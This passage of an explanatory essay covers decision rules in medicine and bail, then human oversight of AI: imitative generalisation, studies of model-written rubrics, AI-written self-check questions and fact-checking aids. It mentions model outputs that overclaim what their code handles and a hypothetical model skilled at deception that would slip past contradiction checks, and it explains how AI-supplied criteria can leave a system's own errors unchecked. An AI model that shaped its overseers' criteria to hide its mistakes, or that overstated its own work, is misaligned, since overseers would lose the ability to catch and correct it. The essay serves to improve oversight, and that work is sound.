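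Sanders and colleagues reviewed 27 trials, but 25 of them tested directive rules, so the trials cannot show which kind of rule works better. The results were mixed. Rules for sore throats cut antibiotic prescriptions by about 14%, and a Canadian rule for neck injuries reduced scans and X-rays without missing injuries, but a similar rule for head injuries did not reduce brain scans. Only three trials had patients' health as their main outcome.

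A hospital in Utrecht ran two studies of a statistical model that predicted whether a patient would feel sick after surgery. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes both. The first randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated over 12,000 patients, either to see each patient's predicted risk on screen or to work as usual. Those who saw the risk gave significantly more anti-sickness drugs, but their patients were sick just as often. In the second study, the screen also recommended a treatment. This time the extra drugs led to less sickness, particularly among high-risk patients (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015, *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*).

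In interviews and a survey, the anaesthetists in the first study said that bare probabilities were hard work to use. They had to weigh the probability against facts that weren't in the model, such as expected painkiller use or a patient's risk of an irregular heartbeat, and then decide how many drugs to give. A recommendation spared them much of that effort.

The comparison between the two formats is weaker evidence than the first study on its own. The second study compared periods before and after the change, and 34 of its 42 anaesthetists had already taken part in the first study and received its results. They may have prescribed more because they had learned that their patients were still getting sick. Kappen and colleagues consider the recommendation a more plausible cause, since both prescribing and sickness changed most where the predicted risk was high.

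Directive help can also be an answer rather than a decision rule. In Utrecht, the computer applied the model to each patient and displayed the result. The directive version gave anaesthetists an answer, while the assistive version gave them information about the case. The ankle rules tell doctors how to decide, but doctors have to work out the answer for each patient themselves. The Utrecht studies therefore support telling busy professionals what to do, but they don't show whether a general rule would have worked as well as the recommendation on the screen.

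### A short checklist for pretrial release

In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) developed "select-regress-and-round", a three-step method for turning a large dataset into a directive rule that a person can apply mentally. They demonstrated it on a decision American judges make soon after an arrest: whether to release the defendant without conditions or set bail. Defendants who can't pay bail often wait for trial in jail.

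1. Select a few facts that predict the outcome. Here these were the defendant's age and the number of court dates the defendant had missed before.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability, which gives each fact a coefficient. Jung and colleagues used past cases in which the judge had released the defendant.
3. Rescale the coefficients so that the largest becomes 10, and round each to a whole number:

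points = round(10 × coefficient ÷ largest coefficient, ignoring signs)

| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

The judge adds the two numbers and releases anyone who scores below a chosen threshold, such as 10.5. A 35-year-old who has missed one court date scores 8 and goes free, while a 22-year-old with the same record scores 12 and has to post bail.

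Jung and colleagues tested the checklist on records of 165,000 cases involving nonviolent offences. The judges had released 69% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. With a threshold of 10.5, the checklist would have released 84%, halving the number who needed bail, and an estimated 13.6% would have missed a court date. It performed almost identically to a complex machine-learning model (a random forest) that used 64 facts about each case. For nearly all of the 23 judges with the most cases, some threshold would have released more defendants than the judge did, with fewer missed court dates.

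Much of the gain came from consistency. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants, while others released about half. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one.

These are estimates, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Jung and colleagues used the real outcome where the judge's decision matched the checklist's, and a statistical prediction where it didn't. The prediction will be too optimistic if judges detained people for good reasons missing from the records, as in the broken-leg problem. Jung and colleagues checked how much such reasons could change the results and concluded that their findings held up.

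The checklist also ignores danger to the public, which the law in that jurisdiction did not allow judges to consider, though judges elsewhere do. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) concerns the Public Safety Assessment, which covers both missed court dates and new crimes. Courts usually give judges this assessment as one input among several.

No judge in the study used the checklist. The estimates show what would happen if judges followed it every time, which is unlikely, because the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did not always follow their algorithm.

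### Memory, selective use and drift

*Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* (Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues, 2004) surveyed Canadian emergency physicians ten years after the rules appeared. Of 376 eligible physicians, 261 replied. All but one knew the rules, and 90% said they used them always or most of the time when the rules applied. But only 42% said they based their decision primarily on the rules. Another 42% also considered a few other factors, and 15% treated the rules as one factor among many.

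The survey also tested the physicians' memory of the rules by asking them to pick out the real components from a list that mixed all five with five plausible alternatives. Only 31% chose all five and no others, although recognising an item on a list is usually easier than recalling it while seeing a patient.

These physicians may still have been deciding mostly by the rules. In *Does a Clinical Decision Rule Guide Physician Decision-Making?* (Brehaut, Wigton and colleagues, 2006), 116 emergency physicians read 20 descriptions of patients with ankle pain and estimated how likely they were to order an X-ray. The researchers varied eight findings across the descriptions and calculated how much weight each physician gave each one. Findings from the rules affected the decisions of about 92% of physicians. Findings that predict fractures but are not in the rules affected about 13%, and irrelevant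 findings affected 5%. However, the descriptions included where the ankle was tender, so the study could not show whether a physician would have forgotten to press there.

Physicians who forget where to press can misapply the Ottawa Ankle Rules in a real examination. *Physicians May Not Recall OAR Clinical Criteria For Ankle Injuries*, a report in the urgent-care journal JUCM, describes a survey of 74 physicians in Riyadh. Almost all (95.9%) knew the rules, but only 36.5% applied them consistently, and 32.4% recognised tenderness at the back edge of the inner malleolus as a criterion. Overlooking tenderness on that side of the ankle was already one of the most common errors in the Canadian trial. The survey was small and has no earlier results to compare with, so it can't show whether knowledge of the rules has declined.

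In the French trial, about a fifth of the original reduction in X-ray use disappeared after the researchers withdrew the meetings, pocket cards and forms at five months and left only posters. Over the next five months, X-ray use in the departments with the rules rose from 78.9% to 83.1%. The loss would be about a third if the rate during the trial was 76%, the figure that Sanders and colleagues give. Reminders may help. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging decision rules*, a 2024 review, describes a trial in which clinicians with pop-up reminders recorded the findings that the ankle rules require for 93% of patients, compared with 62% without reminders. The reminders may have improved the records without improving the examinations.

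Forgetting part of a decision rule does not always make decisions worse. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, studied junior doctors at a small American hospital who were sending 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to intensive care. At a staff conference, the doctors learned about a formula that estimates the risk from seven findings. Months later, Green and Mehr gave them cards with the formula's probabilities in alternate weeks. The cards made no difference, as the doctors sent 57% of patients to intensive care in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without them. But the rate had already fallen to 56% before the cards arrived, and the doctors were identifying heart attacks about as accurately as the formula could. In interviews afterwards, they could not recall the probabilities but remembered the seven findings.

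Green and Mehr suggest that the doctors had learned which facts to look at and no longer needed the arithmetic. Counting the findings, and treating more than two as a warning, worked about as well as the formula. The evidence is limited because the study covered only 292 patients and more than two years separated the first period from the second. Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, adds that the doctors received informal feedback on their decisions for months, which may explain why the change lasted.

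The heart doctors forgot the weights but remembered what to check, whereas many physicians in the ankle surveys had forgotten some of the checks. A doctor who never presses on the inner side of the ankle can miss a fracture while believing she has followed the rule.

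## AI-supplied rules in human oversight of AI

The Ottawa researchers could test their ankle rules against X-rays, which show a fracture regardless of who wrote the rule. People who oversee AI systems often have no check that dependable. Oversight means people checking an AI system's outputs or actions in order to correct, train or stop the system, and it gets harder as AI systems produce work that few people can judge just by reading it. An AI can help by writing the criteria for the check, but then the system being checked, or one much like it, has supplied the standard for its own work.

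Suppose the reviewer's texts come from the same AI that gave her the rule "distrust any text whose cited source you cannot find". If that AI rarely invents references but often misquotes real ones, the rule will catch few of its mistakes. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because whatever leads the AI to misquote sources may also lead it to leave misquotation off a list of things to check. An AI that supplies answers can overlook the same errors. In either case, adding reviewers who rely on the same AI helps little, as in the earlier calculation with five reviewers.

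### Imitative generalisation

Imitative generalisation, a proposal from 2020, would make machine-found guidance central to oversight. People can train a model on questions whose answers they know, but they also want its help with questions they cannot check. A model that tells the truth and one that produces whatever looks right to people may score equally well on the known questions, so people cannot be sure which kind they have trained. The proposal therefore has people, rather than the model, decide how the lessons of the known cases apply to new ones.

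1. Collect known cases, each with a question *x* and its correct answer *y*.
2. Search for a body of background knowledge, *z*, that people can use. It might be a single rule or several pages of rules, assumptions and estimates.
3. Give the best *z* to people, who use it to judge a random sample of the new cases.
4. Train a model to imitate those judgments, and let it judge the remaining new cases.

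In the second step, the best *z* is the one with the highest value of

log P_H(*z*) + Σ log P_H(*y* given *x* and *z*).

P_H is a person's judgment of probability. The first term measures how plausible people find the guidance before they look at the known cases. The second adds up the probability people give to the correct answer in each known case when they take the guidance as true. Guidance scores badly if it sounds absurd or doesn't help people get the known cases right. People couldn't read every candidate, so models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment during the search, while people keep supplying new examples.

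Proponents illustrate the proposal with photographs of dogs. People have to label new photographs without knowing the breeds, but they have a collection of correctly labelled ones. Every husky in that collection is standing on snow, while some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A model trained in the usual way might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. That rule fits the labelled photographs as well as the rule that huskies are big, fluffy dogs resembling wolves, but people find the second rule far more plausible.

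Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 known photographs and that people using either rule give each correct label a probability of 90%. The second term is then 100 × ln 0.9, or −10.5, for both rules. If people think the wolf rule has a 1 in 100 chance of being true and the snow rule 1 in a million, the first terms are −4.6 and −13.8. The wolf rule scores higher, with a total of −15.1 compared with −24.4, and people who use it will recognise a husky on grass.

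The snow rule could still score higher than the wolf rule, because whiteness is easy to see and resemblance to wolves is a matter of opinion. If people using the snow rule gave each correct label a probability of 99%, its total would be −14.8, slightly higher than the wolf rule's. With enough known cases, a rule that people can apply confidently may score higher than a more sensible one, unless it fails on some of those cases.

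Under imitative generalisation, the AI's guidance has to work when people use it, which makes it a rule rather than an explanation. A simpler scheme would have the AI explain each answer and would penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but nothing in that scheme ties the explanation to how the AI reached the answer.

### Objections to the proposal

Critics object that people are bad at judging how likely even simple statements are, which is one reason they need science. A large *z* makes this harder because claims that are each plausible may be implausible together. Proponents reply that people would only have to say which of two versions is more plausible, and that AI tools could help them. They add that people who trust a model's plausibility estimates more than their own can use those instead, so the method should never leave them with a worse starting point. This last reply assumes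 people know when to trust the model, which is the problem the method is meant to solve.

The guidance may also become too long for anyone to read, because some knowledge, such as how to recognise a breed of dog, is hard to put into words. Two AI systems could debate each case and quote only the relevant passages of *z*. This would help people use the guidance, but they would still have to judge whether *z* as a whole was plausible without having read it all. Alternatively, *z* could be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as floppy ears or tails. People could then see if a snow detector was setting off the husky detector. But someone would have to make sure that the notes were true, since a snow detector labelled "husky" would work just as well on the known photographs.

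Finally, the method has to compete with training a model to predict the answers directly. Searching for readable guidance is probably harder, and a person with a few pages of notes may do worse than one who has practised on the known cases for years. Proponents consider the search an open research problem, and they hope that people would do better if AI helped them consult much more guidance. They also concede that the method protects only average quality, so a model that gave a disastrous answer once in a million cases could go unnoticed in training.

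Developers might give up on the method because of its cost, even if it worked. But the method depends on people judging AI outputs better when an AI has written the criteria, and researchers can already test whether they do.

### Rubrics written by a model

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI responses in which one response was known to be better. They chose hard pairs, and in many of them the worse response was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least one and a half times as long as the other. For each request, two annotators independently wrote lists of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists.

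Two experienced annotators then judged 100 of the pairs using each kind of rubric. They picked the better response 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, Google's AI model. With 100 pairs, the margin of error around the 61% is about 10 points either way, so the annotators with Gemini's rubrics may have done barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. When Gemini did the judging itself, it got 83% right with the human-written rubrics and 54% with its own.

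In some cases, the model's rubric reversed the verdict.

| Request | Better response by the human-written rubric | Better response by the model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A graphic description of a real singer's headless body | A refusal | The full description |
| The savings on 120,000 over 30 years, with no interest rate given | A question about the missing rate | A calculation that assumes 3% |
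| Code that translates every possible query from one database language into another | An admission that this is unrealistic, with code for a limited set of queries | Partial code that claims to handle everything |

The first case matters most for safety. The model turned the request into a checklist that covered sensory detail and following the story in full, but not refusing. A rater who followed that checklist would reward the AI for writing what it should have refused. Across all the safety pairs, model judges that wrote their own rubrics, using various methods, picked the better response 25% to 39% of the time, well below chance. With human-written rubrics, they picked it 89% to 95% of the time.

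All three reversals are exceptions to the sensible rule that a good response does what the user asked. The rule fails when the request is harmful, impossible or incomplete. Writing more rubrics didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, write 32 rubrics for each pair instead of four, its accuracy as a judge fell from 48.0% to 46.8%.

The human test can't show whether people would have noticed the rubrics' faults and overridden them, because the raters had to follow the rubric. Someone who could see that a refusal was right still had to mark it down, so the test measures how good the rubrics were. No raters judged the pairs without a rubric, so the test also can't show whether Gemini's rubrics raised or lowered their accuracy. They may have raised it, since seven model judges did slightly better with their own rubrics (47% to 60%) than with none (39%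 to 57%), though still much worse than with human-written ones (73% to 85%).

The human-written rubrics also had advantages that ordinary ones lack, since specialists wrote them in duplicate and the researchers spot-checked some against further responses. Raters using criteria that one editor wrote quickly might not reach 92%. Google has since released stronger models, which may write better rubrics. The result shows that a capable recent model could write criteria that looked reasonable but misled careful raters on hard cases. It doesn't show how often that happens today.

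### Guidance from the model under check

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the circular arrangement directly. They hired 106 British freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, everyone saw the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer.

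The lists did not help, as people who had them were right 73% of the time and people who had only the answer were right 74% of the time. Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every answer without doing any research. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, for whom the researchers had changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each right answer.

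One reason may be that the lists were poor. Specialists thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's questions were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction, although every list for a wrong answer contained at least one that might. The lists could also direct attention to the answer's own steps. For a problem about translating a sentence into Lojban, most of the suggested questions were about whether GPT-4 had interpreted words and phrases correctly. Someone who confirms several of these details may feel that she has checked the answer, even if the mistake is in one she didn't check.

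Despite the bonus, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have counted each one they verified as support for the conclusion.

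Some of that misplaced confidence may not come from the AI, since the questions were hard and a layperson reading about surgery online might become confident in a wrong answer without it. Only ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, too few to settle the question. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied widely. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the answers brought everyone closer to GPT-4's own accuracy, lowering the best researchers' scores and raising those of the worst.

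In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered similar questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an even older model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The finding resembles that of the house-price experiment, in which evidence for every price helped people resist a wrong verdict.

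Everyone in that experiment also received general rules for questioning an AI, such as asking for specific facts first and presenting each possible answer in a new conversation. Because everyone had the rules, the experiment can't show whether they helped. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model had given the wrong one when asked directly. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself, combined its answers to different questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception, so a rule that catches one model's mistakes may not work on its successor.

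GPT-4's lists were specific to each question, so they were closer to a checklist for one case than to a general decision rule. But the bias they failed to correct could also affect how people use general rules. A reviewer who knows that the AI rated a text accurate may search for its source until she finds something that seems good enough. An evaluator deciding whether a highly capable system is safe can guess what the system would claim, and Recchia and colleagues think that this expectation alone could influence the check.

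### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which parts of an AI's work are safe to show to human fact-checkers. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore wanted people to judge those 280 sentences, with whatever help would improve their judgment.

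They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table compares some of the aided groups with the unaided group on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear difference (64.0% against 61.5%) |
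| Label only | More accurate | No significant loss |
| Label and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Label, reasoning and quotations | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
| Full reasoning and labels for both verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Raters over-relied on the AI's labels when these came with its confidence or with its reasoning and quotations. A wrong label shown alone lowered accuracy somewhat, but not significantly. Quotations without the label were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They also helped raters distinguish cases the AI had labelled correctly from those it had labelled incorrectly. When agreement with the AI's hidden label is counted as following advice, *d′* rose from about 0.85 to 1.18.

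Unlike the AI's reasoning, quotations give the rater new information about the case, and she can still use them when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. But the AI chose what to quote. If it missed the page that disproves a claim, raters who relied on its selection would probably miss the page too.

The benefit did not last into a later round, when raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences without help, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with labels and confidence, now made raters less accurate than they were alone. Help that supports beginners may hinder people with practice, so the results of testing any aid, including a rule, hold only for a limited time.

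Nobody in the experiment received a rule, such as "mark a sentence inaccurate unless a quotation supports every claim in it". A natural next test would be to give raters that rule along with the quotations, because the quotations gave them information but no rule for using it.

### Rules about when to rely on an AI

A person can also receive rules about when to trust the AI, rather than criteria for judging its outputs. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding such rules. It starts from records of people doing a task with and without an AI's answers. An algorithm searches these records for groups of similar cases in which people tended to use the AI when they should have ignored it, or the reverse. A language model then describes each group in words. The algorithm looks for cases that the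 description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises the description to correct these errors.

One such group contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather, but not the absence of cars. After the algorithm found a busy city street that resembled this description, the language model added that the highway was uncongested.

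This method reduces the circularity problem because the content of each rule comes from a record of where the AI was right and wrong, although a language model chooses the words. In earlier work by the same researchers, people had to describe such groups of cases themselves, and only half did so accurately.

Mozannar and colleagues taught some participants the rules through short lessons. These participants judged an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the rule and looked at more cases it covered. Others had no lessons but saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever a case fell under a rule, and some had both. The tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

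| Help | Traffic lights, right | Multiple-choice questions, right |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with the AI's answers | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The AI's answers, after lessons on the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The AI's answers, with recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The AI's answers, with lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on the traffic lights but not on the questions. People and the AI were about equally good at spotting traffic lights, so it helped to know which to trust. On the questions, the AI was 20 points better than people alone, and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people already had a good idea of when to doubt it.

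This experiment compares rules with answers more directly than most. Lessons taught people a general rule for deciding whether to trust the AI, while recommendations told them what the same rule implied for the case in front of them. People given lessons did better on both tasks, by 1.2 and 4.6 points, but either difference could be due to chance. People given recommendations could read a description of the rule beside them, so the main differences were that only the lessons included practice with feedback and required people to recognise when the rule applied.

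Giving people both rules and recommendations was no better than giving them the rules alone. In the traffic-light task, people with only the rules pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs. When they also had recommendations, they pressed it on 66.5%, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. That drop may also be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to add recommendations once people know the rules.

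The experiment didn't report accuracy separately for photographs on which a rule failed, and it had no later test without the AI. Rules of this kind can also become outdated when a company updates its model. An update could make "ignore the AI on empty highways" wrong, though a rule about untraceable sources may still hold.

### Checks before relying on an AI's rule

If an organisation wants to use AI-written criteria, people should write at least the first few themselves before they see the AI's version, because a long list makes omissions hard to notice. Even a few human-written criteria may help a lot. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash picked the better response 75.4% of the time with two human-written criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself. Using a different model to write the rest may help, but two models can share a blind spot, as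 the similar failures of seven model judges suggest. A record of the system's past mistakes is a better source of criteria than the system's own account of what to look for.

The next check is to plant exceptions among the outputs people review. Some should be bad outputs that meet every criterion, such as a text that cites a real article but misquotes it. Others should be good outputs that fail a criterion, such as a refusal of a harmful request. Random samples may contain too few of either. Raters also need permission to override the criteria and a place to record why. Otherwise the test will measure only the criteria, as the test with Gemini's rubrics did.

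People who have neither the rule nor the AI's verdict should also judge some outputs. The editor could have a colleague judge a random sample of texts this way while the reviewer judges the same texts with the rule. A specialist would then settle their disagreements without knowing who gave which verdict. If the specialist sided with the colleague in 70% of disagreements, the rule would probably be making the reviewer's judgments worse. But the editor would need about 47 disagreements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from an even split. If the two disagreed on a fifth of texts, each would have to judge about 235.

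The reviewer should also record her own verdict before she sees the AI's, so that she isn't looking for support for a conclusion she has already been given. The editor should repeat the checks when the model changes and when the reviewers become more skilled.
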